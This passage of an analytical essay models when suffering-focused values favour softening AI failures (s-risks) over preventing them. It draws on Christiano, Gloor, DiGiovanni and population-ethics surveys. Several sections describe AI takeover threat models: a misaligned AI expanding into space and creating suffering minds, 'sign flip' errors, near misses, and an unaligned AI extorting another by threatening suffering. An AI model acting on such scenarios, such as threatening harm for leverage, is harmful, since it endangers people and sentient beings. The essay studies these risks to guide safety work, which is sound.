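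Few people have put numbers on this comparison. In a 2017 online discussion, one participant suggested that s-risks might be a million times worse than extinction risks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected that figure, partly because of how it averaged ratios, but agreed that anyone who accepted it should mainly worry about s-risks. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction-type risks, and that the available ways of working on them directly were perhaps 10 times less effective.

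Multiplying Christiano's two guesses gives a break-even point of about 1,000 to 1, though he did not do this calculation himself. An s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as an extinction-type outcome for direct work on each to do equal good. This ratio of badness equals the exchange rate between suffering and happiness only if the s-risk would contain as many units of suffering as the lost future would have contained units of happiness. If it would contain a tenth as many, the exchange rate would have to be about 10,000 to 1 to break even.

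The multiplication's result matches the jump at 1,000 in the linear example only by coincidence. The multiplication leaves out any effect of extinction work on s-risks, whereas in the loss formula, prevention also averts the suffering that a failure would cause. If softening is 10 times less effective than prevention, the best split under the loss formula gives it no money at any finite exchange rate.

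Suppose that prevention also lowers the probability of s-risks, but by only 5% as much, proportionally, as it lowers the probability of extinction. This halves the advantage of direct work on s-risks and doubles the break-even point to 2,000. At 10%, prevention reduces s-risks as fast as direct work does, so there is no break-even point. A small overlap between the two problems is therefore enough to overturn the estimate. The size of the overlap depends on what causes s-risks. Preventing AI failure averts the suffering that an uncontrolled AI would cause, but not the suffering that a sadistic dictator would cause with a perfectly obedient AI.

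Christiano made an exception for research. He thought that understanding s-risks better and looking for new ways to reduce them was much more attractive than any direct work then available, and probably worth some resources even for people who weigh suffering and happiness in a more ordinary way. The formula supports this, because if research found a form of softening that was more productive than prevention, there would be a finite critical rate where none existed before. No change in values could achieve that.

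Others are more hopeful about direct work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. But like Gloor, it suggests that they may be easier to avoid, since this may require only rough control over an AI's preferences and solutions to certain parts of the alignment problem. Fewer people also work on avoiding them, so more of the best opportunities should still be open. The guide calls the overall comparison unclear. It notes that these parts of the alignment problem deserve priority only if people with other goals would not solve them anyway, and that some work done for other reasons may already reduce s-risks.

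This disagreement can determine whether a critical rate exists at all. Suppose that one AI failure in 100 is an s-risk, that each s-risk contains as much suffering as a success would contain happiness, and that the other failures contain no suffering. Then s₀/H is 0.01. The critical rate is 100 if softening is twice as productive as prevention, but there is no critical rate if softening is only a tenth as productive.

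Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, dispute the probability, arguing that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. If half of all failures were s-risks of the size just assumed, s₀/H would be 0.5, and softening that was twice as productive as prevention would deserve money at exchange rates of 2 or higher. But s₀/H also depends on the size of the s-risks, which varies widely. Sotala and Gloor count as an s-risk any outcome with severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They also cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, so an outcome could meet this definition even if its suffering were minute compared with the happiness of a civilisation that had settled the galaxy. They also describe a much worse category, in which miserable lives outnumber happy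 ones over the whole future. Two people could therefore agree that one failure in 100 is an s-risk and still differ about s₀/H by a factor of billions.

### Estimates of the suffering in an AI failure

No forecast or survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate how much suffering an AI failure would involve. Recent work estimates related quantities, mostly probabilities and deaths.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate is 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 1% and 2% if it progresses slowly. Such a catastrophe need not be an AI failure in the sense used here, and with proportional returns the probability of failure does not affect the split. The calculation still needs a value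 for s₀.

Estimates of deaths are a poor proxy for estimates of suffering. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that about half of the people alive would die if misaligned AI took over, with a 25% chance of human extinction. An AI that cared even slightly about humans might spare them, because keeping them alive would take a tiny fraction of its resources. The notes count as deaths some changes that people would consider worse than death, such as rewriting a person's preferences without consent. They mention that an AI might mistreat humans to carry out a threat, but do not estimate how much suffering would result.

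The fate of the survivors would hardly affect s₀/H if a success would have led to the settlement of space. Suppose that all 8 billion people now alive survived a takeover in misery, and that a success would have filled just one star system with 10²⁵ happy lives. If each life counts as one unit, s₀/H would be less than one in a quadrillion. With softening four times as productive as prevention, the critical rate would be in the hundreds of trillions. A failure can contain enough suffering to matter at ordinary exchange rates only if the AI creates new minds that suffer, in enormous numbers or with enormous intensity.

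Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The experts imagined the world ten years after the creation of the first digital mind and rated the combined welfare of all digital minds from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Of the 52 who answered this question, 20% expected a negative balance. The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, slightly above the neutral point of 4. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

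These answers are hard to convert into a value for s₀. The question was about digital minds in general, and several of the reasons for optimism depend on people staying in charge. For example, designers might build digital minds to be happy, and customers might prefer contented assistants. Both reasons would be much weaker after an AI failure. The experts were also asked for a net balance, so each answer already includes the expert's own exchange rate.

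Carl Shulman has argued that if future civilisations spend some resources on producing pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible, even a weak preference for pleasure could tip the total towards happiness. Sotala and Gloor observe that this may fail if a single uncompassionate power prevents anyone from creating that happiness, as would be the case in many AI failures. They also suggest that an AI might give its worker programs something like fear or pain, which produce specific responses to specific problems, but have less use for joy, which encourages play and exploration. If so, the loss formula is roughly right to assume that a failure contains no happiness. But this argument depends on a theory of human emotion, and it is unclear whether software would need either kind of feeling.

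As an illustration, an essay on near misses on the website Reducing Suffering suggests that the future might contain, on average, a millionth of the suffering that would be possible. In a "sign flip", by contrast, engineers give an AI an accurate description of human values but an error makes the AI minimise them, so it creates as much suffering as it can. According to the essay, a milder near miss, such as a universe of badly designed minds living with something like depression or schizophrenia, would probably involve far less suffering per mind, because the AI would not be trying to cause it.

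Suppose typical failures contain a millionth of the possible suffering, and the greatest possible suffering is as large as the happiness in a success. Then s₀/H is 0.000001, and the critical rate is 333,000 if softening is four times as productive as prevention. Now suppose one failure in 1,000 is a sign flip. Then s₀/H rises to about 0.001, and the critical rate falls to 333. The sign flips account for 99.9% of the expected suffering, so the critical rate depends almost entirely on how common they are.

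Nobody knows how common such errors would be, although they do happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a case at OpenAI where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. This did no serious harm, and it is weak evidence of how often such an error would survive in a system powerful enough to take over. It does suggest that some failures could be made less bad with little effort. The essay on near misses mentions sanity checks and having independent teams specify the same goals, which might remove much of the expected suffering even if most failures remained as likely as before.

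The value of the worst outcomes also depends on the moral view. In a made-up example, MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A worst feasible future is worth −1 on two of their three views and −10,000 on the third, which limits how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract. Suppose a success would be a best feasible future, one failure in 10,000 would be a worst feasible future, and all other failures would have a value of 0. With α = 0.5 and β = 2 again, softening gets no money on the first two views and 55% of the budget on the third. Someone who gives the three views equal credence and averages their values gets −3,334, which is almost exactly the value at which softening should first get money. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that this kind of average depends heavily on how the views are put on a common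 scale.

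## Can a high weight on suffering make preventing AI failure harmful?

The loss formula so far includes no suffering in a successful future. But such a future might contain a great deal of it, and someone who gives suffering enough weight could judge that future to be bad. That alone does not make preventing AI failure harmful, because the failure may be even worse.

### Two thresholds

Let g be the suffering in a success. A success is then worth H − w × g, and a failure is still worth −w × s. An empty future is worth zero, so a success is worse than an empty future when

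w > H/g

Prevention replaces a failure with a success, so its value depends on the difference between the two, H − w × (g − s). If a success contains no more suffering than a failure, this difference is positive at every finite exchange rate. Prevention can be harmful only if g is larger than s, and then only when

w > H/(g − s)

If H = 1, g = 0.002 and s = 0.001, the thresholds are 500 and 1,000. A success then contains twice as much suffering as a failure. This could happen just because a flourishing civilisation creates far more minds than a failed AI does, even if only a tiny fraction of them suffer.

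| Exchange rate w | Value of a success | Value of a failure | Gain from replacing a failure with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 750 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1,500 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A person with a rate of 750 would prefer an empty universe to a successful future. She should still support preventing AI failure, because failure would not leave the universe empty.

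Suffering in a success also changes the best split of the budget. The marginal condition becomes

a / b = w × s / (H − w × (g − s))

The right-hand side reaches 1 at the first threshold. At exchange rates above that threshold, softening is the better use of the next unit of money even if its proportional return is no higher than prevention's. If successes contained no suffering, this could not happen at any finite rate. Suffering in successes also lowers the critical rate, from 333 to 200 when softening is four times as productive as prevention.

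Softening failures can turn prevention from good to harmful. If it halves s, the second threshold drops from 1,000 to 667, because a milder failure is a better alternative to a bad success. The person with a rate of 750 would then have reason to stop supporting prevention. Reducing the suffering in successes raises the second threshold, which disappears once g falls to the level of s.

Most of the suffering may also be in successes. If the probability of failure is 10%, expected suffering is 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.0018 in successes and 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 in failures. Cutting the suffering in successes by 1% would then do 18 times as much good as cutting the suffering in failures by 1%, whatever the exchange rate.

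### The expected ratio of happiness to suffering

The first threshold, H/g, is the ratio of happiness to suffering in a success. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor use a ratio like this to judge all work on extinction risk. They consider the work positive only if the ratio a person expects is greater than her exchange rate. This test is right if extinction would leave the universe empty, because s is then zero and the two thresholds are equal. If a failed AI would create minds that suffer, the test is too strict, and the second threshold should replace it.

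The answer depends heavily on the forecast ratio of happiness to suffering. At the ratio of 1,000,000 to 1 that Althaus and Gloor rejected, a success would be good at any exchange rate below a million. Their objection about unknown sources of suffering is stronger than it may look, because even a small chance of much more suffering can greatly lower the expected ratio. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that the ratio will be a million to one, but allows a 1% chance that the future will contain as much suffering as happiness. If the amount of happiness is the same in both cases, the expected ratio is only about 100 to 1.

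Althaus and Gloor also suspect that people judge a good future more likely because they want one. They point out that technology has so far made life worse for farmed animals, despite most people's good intentions. These are reasons to distrust very high ratios, but they do not show what the right ratio is.

Preventing AI failure could be good on average even if the typical future is bad. Althaus and Gloor expect most of the happiness to come from a few unlikely scenarios with vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be good than the average suggests. A future with an s-risk can also contain far more happiness than suffering. In their example of 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones, happiness outweighs suffering by ten billion to one if each unhappy life is as bad as each happy life is good.

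### Downside-focused and upside-focused views

In 2018, Gloor proposed a distinction based on priorities rather than on whether the future is good. A downside-focused view, given the facts, mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An upside-focused view gives great importance to achieving very good futures. Someone can hold an upside-focused view without thinking happiness matters more than suffering, if she believes happiness is easier to create than suffering is to prevent.

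Gloor counted a view as clearly downside-focused if it makes reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. He thought that priorities depend on further details at lower rates. A downside-focused view does not imply that prevention is harmful. In the example above, a person with a rate of 300 should put part of the budget into softening, but she still considers a success good and prevention worthwhile.

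He illustrated the difference with a "flawed paradise" in which 99% of lives are happy and 1% are constantly miserable. This is nearly as good as a perfect paradise on an upside-focused view, but well on the way to a future of astronomical suffering on a strongly downside-focused one. If a miserable life contains as many units of suffering as a happy life contains units of happiness, H/g is 99, and the flawed paradise is worse than nothing at any exchange rate above 99.

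Gloor was also fairly pessimistic about how the future would go. He estimated that a near-ideal future, with close to the maximum happiness and only some suffering, was about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which civilisation spreads into space but contains much less happiness. His first impression was nearer 100 times, but he lowered this because others were more optimistic. Developments that could make him more optimistic included several countries banning factory farming, a far-reaching international agreement on AI, and breakthroughs in AI alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its developers intend.

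The threshold depends on how much suffering the likelier futures contain, as well as on these odds. Suppose a near-ideal future contains 1 unit of happiness and negligible suffering, and the 40 likelier futures each contain 0.01 units of happiness. If each of the 40 also contains 0.001 units of suffering, the threshold is the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering, 1.4 to 0.04, or 35. If each contains 0.01 units of suffering, the threshold is 3.5. In both cases, the near-ideal future supplies 71% of the expected happiness, while the likelier futures supply nearly all the suffering. Gloor thought that futures with almost nothing but suffering were also very rare, and that most would mix happiness and suffering. His odds also cover futures controlled by a failed AI, so they probably understate the chance of a near-ideal future after a success.

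### Why AI failure differs from other extinction risks

A pandemic or nuclear war that killed everyone would end technological progress on Earth, at least for a very long time, whereas a misaligned superintelligent AI would advance it. Gloor expected such an AI to expand into space, because more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, and to create suffering minds whenever this helped it even slightly. An AI catastrophe would therefore often involve an s-risk too.

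By contrast, Gloor tentatively judged that, on downside-focused views, preventing other extinction risks would do more harm than good, even counting the benefits of a more stable world. He thought that large biological or nuclear catastrophes had an 80% to 93% chance of only delaying the spread into space, since survivors would probably rebuild, but that preventing all of them would still make that spread, and the suffering it might bring, 10% to 20% more likely.

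*Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) gives more weight to those benefits. Reducing the sources of extinction risk also reduces the risk of catastrophes that people survive, which Rozendal expects to make the long-term future worse. Reducing extinction risk could then be good even if the future were worse than extinction. This argument applies less to AI, where the catastrophe is more likely to be permanent, so the case for preventing AI failure depends more on the comparison between g and s.

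Gloor thought that alignment would make g much smaller than s. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations or use worker programs that could suffer, but it would give up some efficiency to reduce that suffering, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. If he was right, a high exchange rate strengthens the case for preventing AI failure, because prevention would both save happiness and avert suffering.

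### Near misses

Alignment work can also turn some of the remaining failures into near misses, where the AI's goals are almost right. Gloor expected most near misses to cause no more suffering than an ordinary failure, but thought the worst might cause far more, because an almost aligned AI could create enormous numbers of minds and get something important about them wrong.

He counted as near misses some futures that the loss formula treats as successes. An AI might do exactly what its creators want, but they might hate some group of people, or give everyone, including a few sadists, vast resources to use as they please. Its creators might also fix a definition of suffering too early and leave out minds they would later have cared about, such as simple digital minds resembling insects. Mistakes like these raise g rather than s.

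A well-aligned AI can also attract threats. An unaligned AI competing with it might try to extort resources by threatening to create suffering. The threat would be pointless against an AI that did not care about suffering.

A small number of near misses can lower the exchange rate at which alignment work becomes harmful. Suppose the work lowers the probability of failure from 10% to 9%, with H, g and s as in the first table. Suppose it also turns one in 1,000 of the remaining failures into a near miss with 0.1 units of suffering, a hundred times as much as in a typical failure. The work then becomes harmful at an exchange rate of about 530 instead of 1,000.

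Even if successes contain no suffering (g = 0), near misses can make the work harmful above some exchange rate. That threshold is about 1,280 if one in 500 failures is a near miss, but if only one in 1,000 is, the work is good at every exchange rate. It is unclear whether better alignment methods would make near misses rarer or more common.

Gloor therefore considered alignment work probably positive on downside-focused views, though its results could vary widely. He expected it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers gave little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they focused closely on them. He favoured corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them, because this would leave more time to notice mistakes. He also liked the idea of first building an AI with limited effects, to stabilise the world and prevent an arms race, and thought that early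 systems should not be designed to represent human values in full. Following this advice can reduce both p and s, so people with very different exchange rates can support it.

### Would people cause less suffering than their replacements?

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) makes the most detailed case that saving humanity is good on a wide range of moral views. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about s-risks, published a critique of it in 2021. He and Brauner and Grosse-Holz disagree about how much weight suffering deserves, but they would still disagree on several other points if they used the same exchange rate.

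Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people, with more knowledge and time to reflect, should tend to value some of the same things that we would value on reflection. If they don't, they would more likely care about unrelated things than want the exact opposite. As in Shulman's argument, the happiness that people create on purpose could outweigh the suffering that arises as a side effect, because few people want suffering for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that human expansion into space would be bad in expectation only on views that put relatively strong weight on avoiding bad things.

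In the loss formula, this is an argument that H/g is high. DiGiovanni gave two kinds of reply. One was about values. He defended views that give suffering much greater weight, including some on which no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Someone who accepts these views can agree with Brauner and Grosse-Holz's entire forecast and still reject their conclusion.

His other reply combined a factual claim with a different account of what is good. Many people think a good future needs many things besides happiness, such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and contact with reality. Intense pain is bad whether or not these are present. If a good future needs all of them, while pain alone can make a future bad, a given effort may produce less good than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose. If this cut H to a tenth in the first example, the thresholds would fall from 500 and 1,000 to 50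 and 100 with no change in anyone's exchange rate.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that the future's value could switch between positive and negative for reasons unrelated to the exchange rate. They built a rough model in which today's mix of humans and animals spreads into space. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, the future was good, because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of that number, insects and other small animals counted for much more, and the future was bad. They did not rely on this model for their conclusion, since a civilisation that could settle other stars would probably differ greatly from ours.

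The two sides also disagreed about what would happen without people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that another species, extraterrestrials or a misaligned AI might settle the same region of space and treat its inhabitants worse. DiGiovanni wrote that if these replacements would take over with probability q and be x times as bad as people, someone who thinks human expansion is bad should see saving humanity as good only if x is greater than 1/q.

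Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed that q was 30% for non-human civilisations after human extinction, so these would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as people. After an AI failure, q should be much higher, because the AI already exists and would probably expand. If q is 90%, the AI needs to be only about 1.1 times as bad as people. For someone concerned only with suffering, q × x is the same as s/g, so the condition is that s is greater than g.

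Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that nearly all moral views would favour a future based on human values over one run by an AI with arbitrary goals. Even on the most sceptical view they considered, they judged that preventing extinction from misaligned AI was probably good, while other targeted work on extinction risk was roughly neutral. By contrast, DiGiovanni found it plausible, though only very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people would. People want sentient life to spread and might take wild animals with them or simulate large numbers of them, whereas an AI indifferent to minds might do none of this.

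No choice of exchange rate can resolve this disagreement about whether g is larger than s. If Brauner and Grosse-Holz are right, no finite rate makes prevention harmful. If DiGiovanni's tentative guess is right, some rate does, but it may be very high. For example, if a success contains 0.002 units of suffering and a failure 0.0019, the second threshold is 10,000, twenty times the first. The threshold matters most on views without a finite rate. If the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's argument that some suffering cannot be compensated for is sound, only the amounts of that suffering in a success and in a failure would matter.

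### Rescuing others

People might also reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a deliberately rough estimate of whether this could outweigh the suffering people would create. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about and that, if it does, a quarter of altruistic resources would go to relieving their suffering. They also assume that future people will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite ones.

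With these numbers, 1/40 of the resources, or 2.5%, go to the opposite aims and create new suffering. Rescue gets 20% × 25% of the remainder, or about 5%. Someone who cares only about suffering would favour human expansion, because it relieves about twice as much suffering as it creates. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this amount of relief an upper bound, since there may not be enough suffering elsewhere to use that much help.

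DiGiovanni accepted every assumption except the 40 to 1 ratio, which he thought should be 10 to 1 at most. He argued that civilisations that spread widely will probably want more life, so their attempts to help might increase suffering. At 10 to 1, harmful spending takes about 10% of the resources by the same approximation, and rescue takes about 4.5%, which reverses the conclusion. Both ratios are guesses with almost no evidence behind them, and the break-even ratio of 21 to 1 lies between them.

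Neither calculation uses an exchange rate, because both count only suffering. In the loss formula, successful rescue would reduce g, and g would be negative if people relieved more suffering than they created. Prevention would then be good at every exchange rate. But this could happen only if there were suffering to relieve and people chose to relieve it. An AI failure might also change the lives of beings elsewhere.

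### Leaving the decision to later generations

A person whose exchange rate is above the second threshold might be wrong about her values. She could therefore still choose to prevent AI failure, so that wiser descendants can decide whether to spread into space. Extinction would remove that choice, and the benefit of keeping it open is called option value.

Gloor agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz that descendants who gave up expansion for moral reasons would reduce expected suffering only to a limited extent. Such descendants would probably have expanded carefully anyway. Most of the expected suffering comes from futures controlled by careless or indifferent agents, who would not give up expansion.

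Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate option value with invented numbers. They give equal chances to good and indifferent future agents, and to a suffering-focused and a balanced moral view. On the suffering-focused view, expansion is worth −10 under good agents and −100 under indifferent ones. On the balanced view, it is worth 100 and −5. The average of the four cases is −3.75. If good agents refrain from expanding whenever the suffering-focused view is correct, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, but the −100 does not change. Option value also requires people to remain in control, so it gives some reason to prevent AI failure, but little protection against a success that goes badly.

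### Cooperation between people with different values

Even if preventing AI failure were harmful by someone's values, it would not follow that she should try to cause a failure or obstruct people trying to prevent one. DiGiovanni argued against any attempt to increase extinction risk. Such an attempt could discredit the cause of reducing suffering, damage cooperation with people who have other values, and cause catastrophes that do not end in extinction but leave the world worse. Someone doubtful about prevention could work on reducing suffering instead.

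Gloor also thought that morality includes respect for other people's goals, and nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. He recommended giving more weight to work that other people value and less to work they consider harmful. Althaus and Gloor ask people concerned with s-risks to complement efforts to save humanity by attending to what could go wrong.

The loss formula shows how much both sides could gain from such a compromise. In the first example, the chance of failure is 10%, and the two people have exchange rates of 1 and 1,500. Halving the chance of failure adds about 0.05 to the value of the future for the first person and subtracts 0.025 for the second. The second person would recover this loss if the suffering in successes fell by only 0.9%, and a larger cut would leave both better off than before. Such a small cut is enough because at least nine in ten futures in this example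 are successes, and the second person gives great weight to the suffering in them.

It is unclear whether anyone could deliver that cut, and a promise to protect digital minds once AI is safe would be hard to enforce. Gloor's suggestions avoid some of this difficulty because they do not depend on a later promise. He thought careful AI policy, international cooperation and alignment methods that guard against the worst failures would serve both groups from the start. He expected this overlap to last unless short timelines put the AI safety community under strong pressure, which might make the two groups' priorities diverge more sharply.

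## Which finite exchange rates do people accept, and why?

The thresholds worked out so far matter only if people hold exchange rates near them. In the main survey, the average answers implied rates of about 1.5 to 3, far below most of those thresholds. In a pilot with a slightly different question, the typical answer implied a rate of 100.

### How many happy people outweigh one unhappy person?

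*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In the first, 474 Americans considered a world of 1,000 people. One group read that some of these people were always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one, which is an exchange rate of about 3 if each person counts as one unit. A second group stated what percentage of the time everyone would have to be happy, and their average answer was 75%.

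These participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues therefore told another 278 people that the good and bad experiences were mild and exactly equally intense, so that an hour of each would feel neutral overall to anyone who lived through both. The average answer fell to about 61%, a rate of roughly 1.5, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, in effect weighting the two equally. In an experiment that also used mild experiences but didn't say they were equally intense, the average was 65%, and only 20% answered 50% or 51%. Some of the apparent extra weight on suffering therefore seems to come from beliefs about intensity.

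The wording could explain the rest. Stijn Bruers was one of two experts who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of published research. According to David Reinstein's summary, Bruers suggested also asking what percentage of unhappy people would make the world negative overall. Participants might want a clear majority in both cases. If they called a world good only when at least 60% of people were happy, and bad only when at least 60% were unhappy, their answers would be consistent with equal weights. Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none, so it seems nobody has tried this.

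Two of the original experiments fit Bruers's explanation. In one, participants rated how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, the happy person scored 5.06 and the unhappy person 3.08, almost the same distance from 4. The second experiment, with 369 people, showed the same symmetry whether the world started empty or with 10 billion people.

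Caviola and colleagues suggest instead that people judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole. If so, the symmetrical result may be more relevant to AI risk, because prevention and softening both change what the future contains. But a seven-point scale is coarse, so someone who thought the unhappy person mattered three times as much could still have moved one step from the middle in both cases.

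In the pilot with the much higher rate, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world in which 10 people generally suffered, and stated how many generally happy people the world would need to contain. The median answer was 1,000. In an even smaller study from 2001, which Caviola and colleagues describe, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would give a stranger one minute of intense pain so that another stranger could have ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and the lowest number of minutes of pleasure that anyone would accept was 800. Both studies asked about causing suffering, which people may be reluctant to do even when they think the outcome is good on balance, so the answers probably overstate the weight they give to suffering itself.

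### Do the answers follow the numbers?

In an experiment with 356 people, Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. They varied whether the happy and unhappy people had mild or extreme feelings. The last column below converts the average answers into exchange rates, using the scale's units.

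| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person | Implied rate w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1.6 | About 160 |

Someone who took the scale literally and weighed happiness and suffering equally would have answered 99% in the third case and 1% in the fourth. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but far too little. Perhaps they imagined mild feelings as stronger than 1 unit, but even at 10 units, the implied rates in the last two rows would be 0.45 and 16. The rates of 1.8 and 2.6 look reasonable mainly because the intensities of happiness and suffering happened to match.

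Preferences also depend on population size. In another experiment, 789 participants compared civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants always preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that most people therefore care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one, and that the difference may be even greater at astronomical scales.

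The difference remained when Caviola and colleagues controlled for people's general preferences about population size. But the trend with size is weaker evidence than it appears. Between the smallest and largest comparisons, support for the larger civilisation fell by 1.4 points on the seven-point scale when its members were happy, and by 1.2 points when they were neither happy nor unhappy. Most of the decline therefore seems to have little to do with happiness. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out. The median participant also gave 100, rather than zero, as the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation.

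### Trading years of life

Health economists ask how much healthy life people would give up to avoid time in a very bad state. They score health states on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, so a state people consider worse than death has a negative score.

*Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* explains the current method for such states. A person compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with a shorter life in full health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two lives equally good. The score is that length in years minus 10, divided by 10. Someone who settles on four years gives the state a score of −0.6, because she would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones.

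*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,200 adults. Its model gives a score of −0.567 to the worst health state, which combines the most severe problems with mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and mood. By this estimate, people would give up about 5.7 healthy years to avoid ten years in that state, an exchange rate of 0.57 healthy years per bad year.

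This does not show that people give suffering less weight than happiness. A healthy year is not a year of bliss, and even a year in the worst state may contain things people value, such as time with their children. The method also caps the rate at 1, because nobody can give up more than the ten healthy years on offer, so a score cannot go below −1. Someone who would need a thousand healthy years to make up for one bad year would therefore get the same score as someone who would need only one.

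An older procedure allowed higher rates. Interviewers looked for a mix of healthy and bad years that a person considered no better or worse than immediate death. If the mix is nine healthy years and one bad year, the bad year cancels the nine healthy ones and scores −9. According to *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants*, researchers criticised this approach because it could produce extremely negative scores, and because these might not be on the same scale as the positive ones.

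Results also vary between studies. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, put the worst state at −0.285 for England, half the new UK figure. They found that 5% of states were worse than death, compared with over a third in the older set of scores. Some of the variation may come from the interviews. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports that adding healthy years before or after the bad state caused serious framing effects in earlier studies, and that people found the task difficult.

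These interviews also differ from decisions about AI risk because someone dividing an AI budget is choosing on behalf of others. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that respondents think about their own health, and that people may answer differently when asked how a health service should spend its money. For example, many say that end-of-life care should put improving patients' quality of life before extending their lives.

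### How much individuals differ

Two anecdotes from online discussions of s-risks show how widely personal trade-offs can differ. One person would endure an hour of the worst pain they had ever felt to gain three more hours of life, but not to gain one, which puts their rate between 1 and 3. Another would accept one second of extreme suffering for ten years of extreme bliss, a rate of about 300 million, but said the ratio was highly unstable and changed with the scenario. In a survey of 99 people cited by the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% would not accept a minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

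An average can hide such differences. Suppose one participant says that 50% of people must be happy and another says 99%. The average is 74.5%, which implies a rate of about 3. But their own rates are 1 and 99, and neither would accept a budget based on a rate of 3. The second reviewer for The Unjournal similarly complained that an average of different moral positions need not be anyone's view.

### Reasons for giving suffering more weight

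A person who says that suffering counts for more than happiness may be making a factual claim about minds or giving suffering more moral weight. The philosopher Travis Timmerman separates the two. He thinks it is largely an empirical question whether welfare can fall further below neutral than it can rise above it, and he would not be surprised if it could. He would be somewhat surprised, though, to discover an asymmetry in value itself.

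Whether the worst pains are more intense than the greatest joys is a factual question about minds. If they are, a rate above 1 is justified when the units are days or people, because a day of torture contains more suffering than a day of joy contains happiness. If the forecast already measures suffering by its intensity, raising w for this reason would count the intensity twice. The difference in intensity may also be limited to animals like us. A rate of 3 based on human torture and human love is weak evidence about the right rate for digital minds, whose feelings could have a different range.

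One reason to give suffering more moral weight than happiness is that relieving it is more urgent. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* argues that someone in pain needs help, whereas nobody is harmed if a happy person never comes into existence. This matters for AI risk because most of the happiness that a failure would destroy belongs to people who do not yet exist. But if their absence is no loss at all, the happiness at stake counts for almost nothing, and the argument supports a more extreme view than a finite exchange rate. Someone who accepts a finite rate, such as 10, has to treat urgency as one consideration among several and allow that creating happy people is still good.

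Most participants' answers in Caviola and colleagues' work fit that weaker version, since on average they thought a new happy person made the world better. The researchers also suggest that people might think creating a happy person is good but not obligatory, and creating an unhappy one is forbidden. If so, urgency would affect what people feel obliged to do but not how they rank outcomes, and including it in w would be a mistake.

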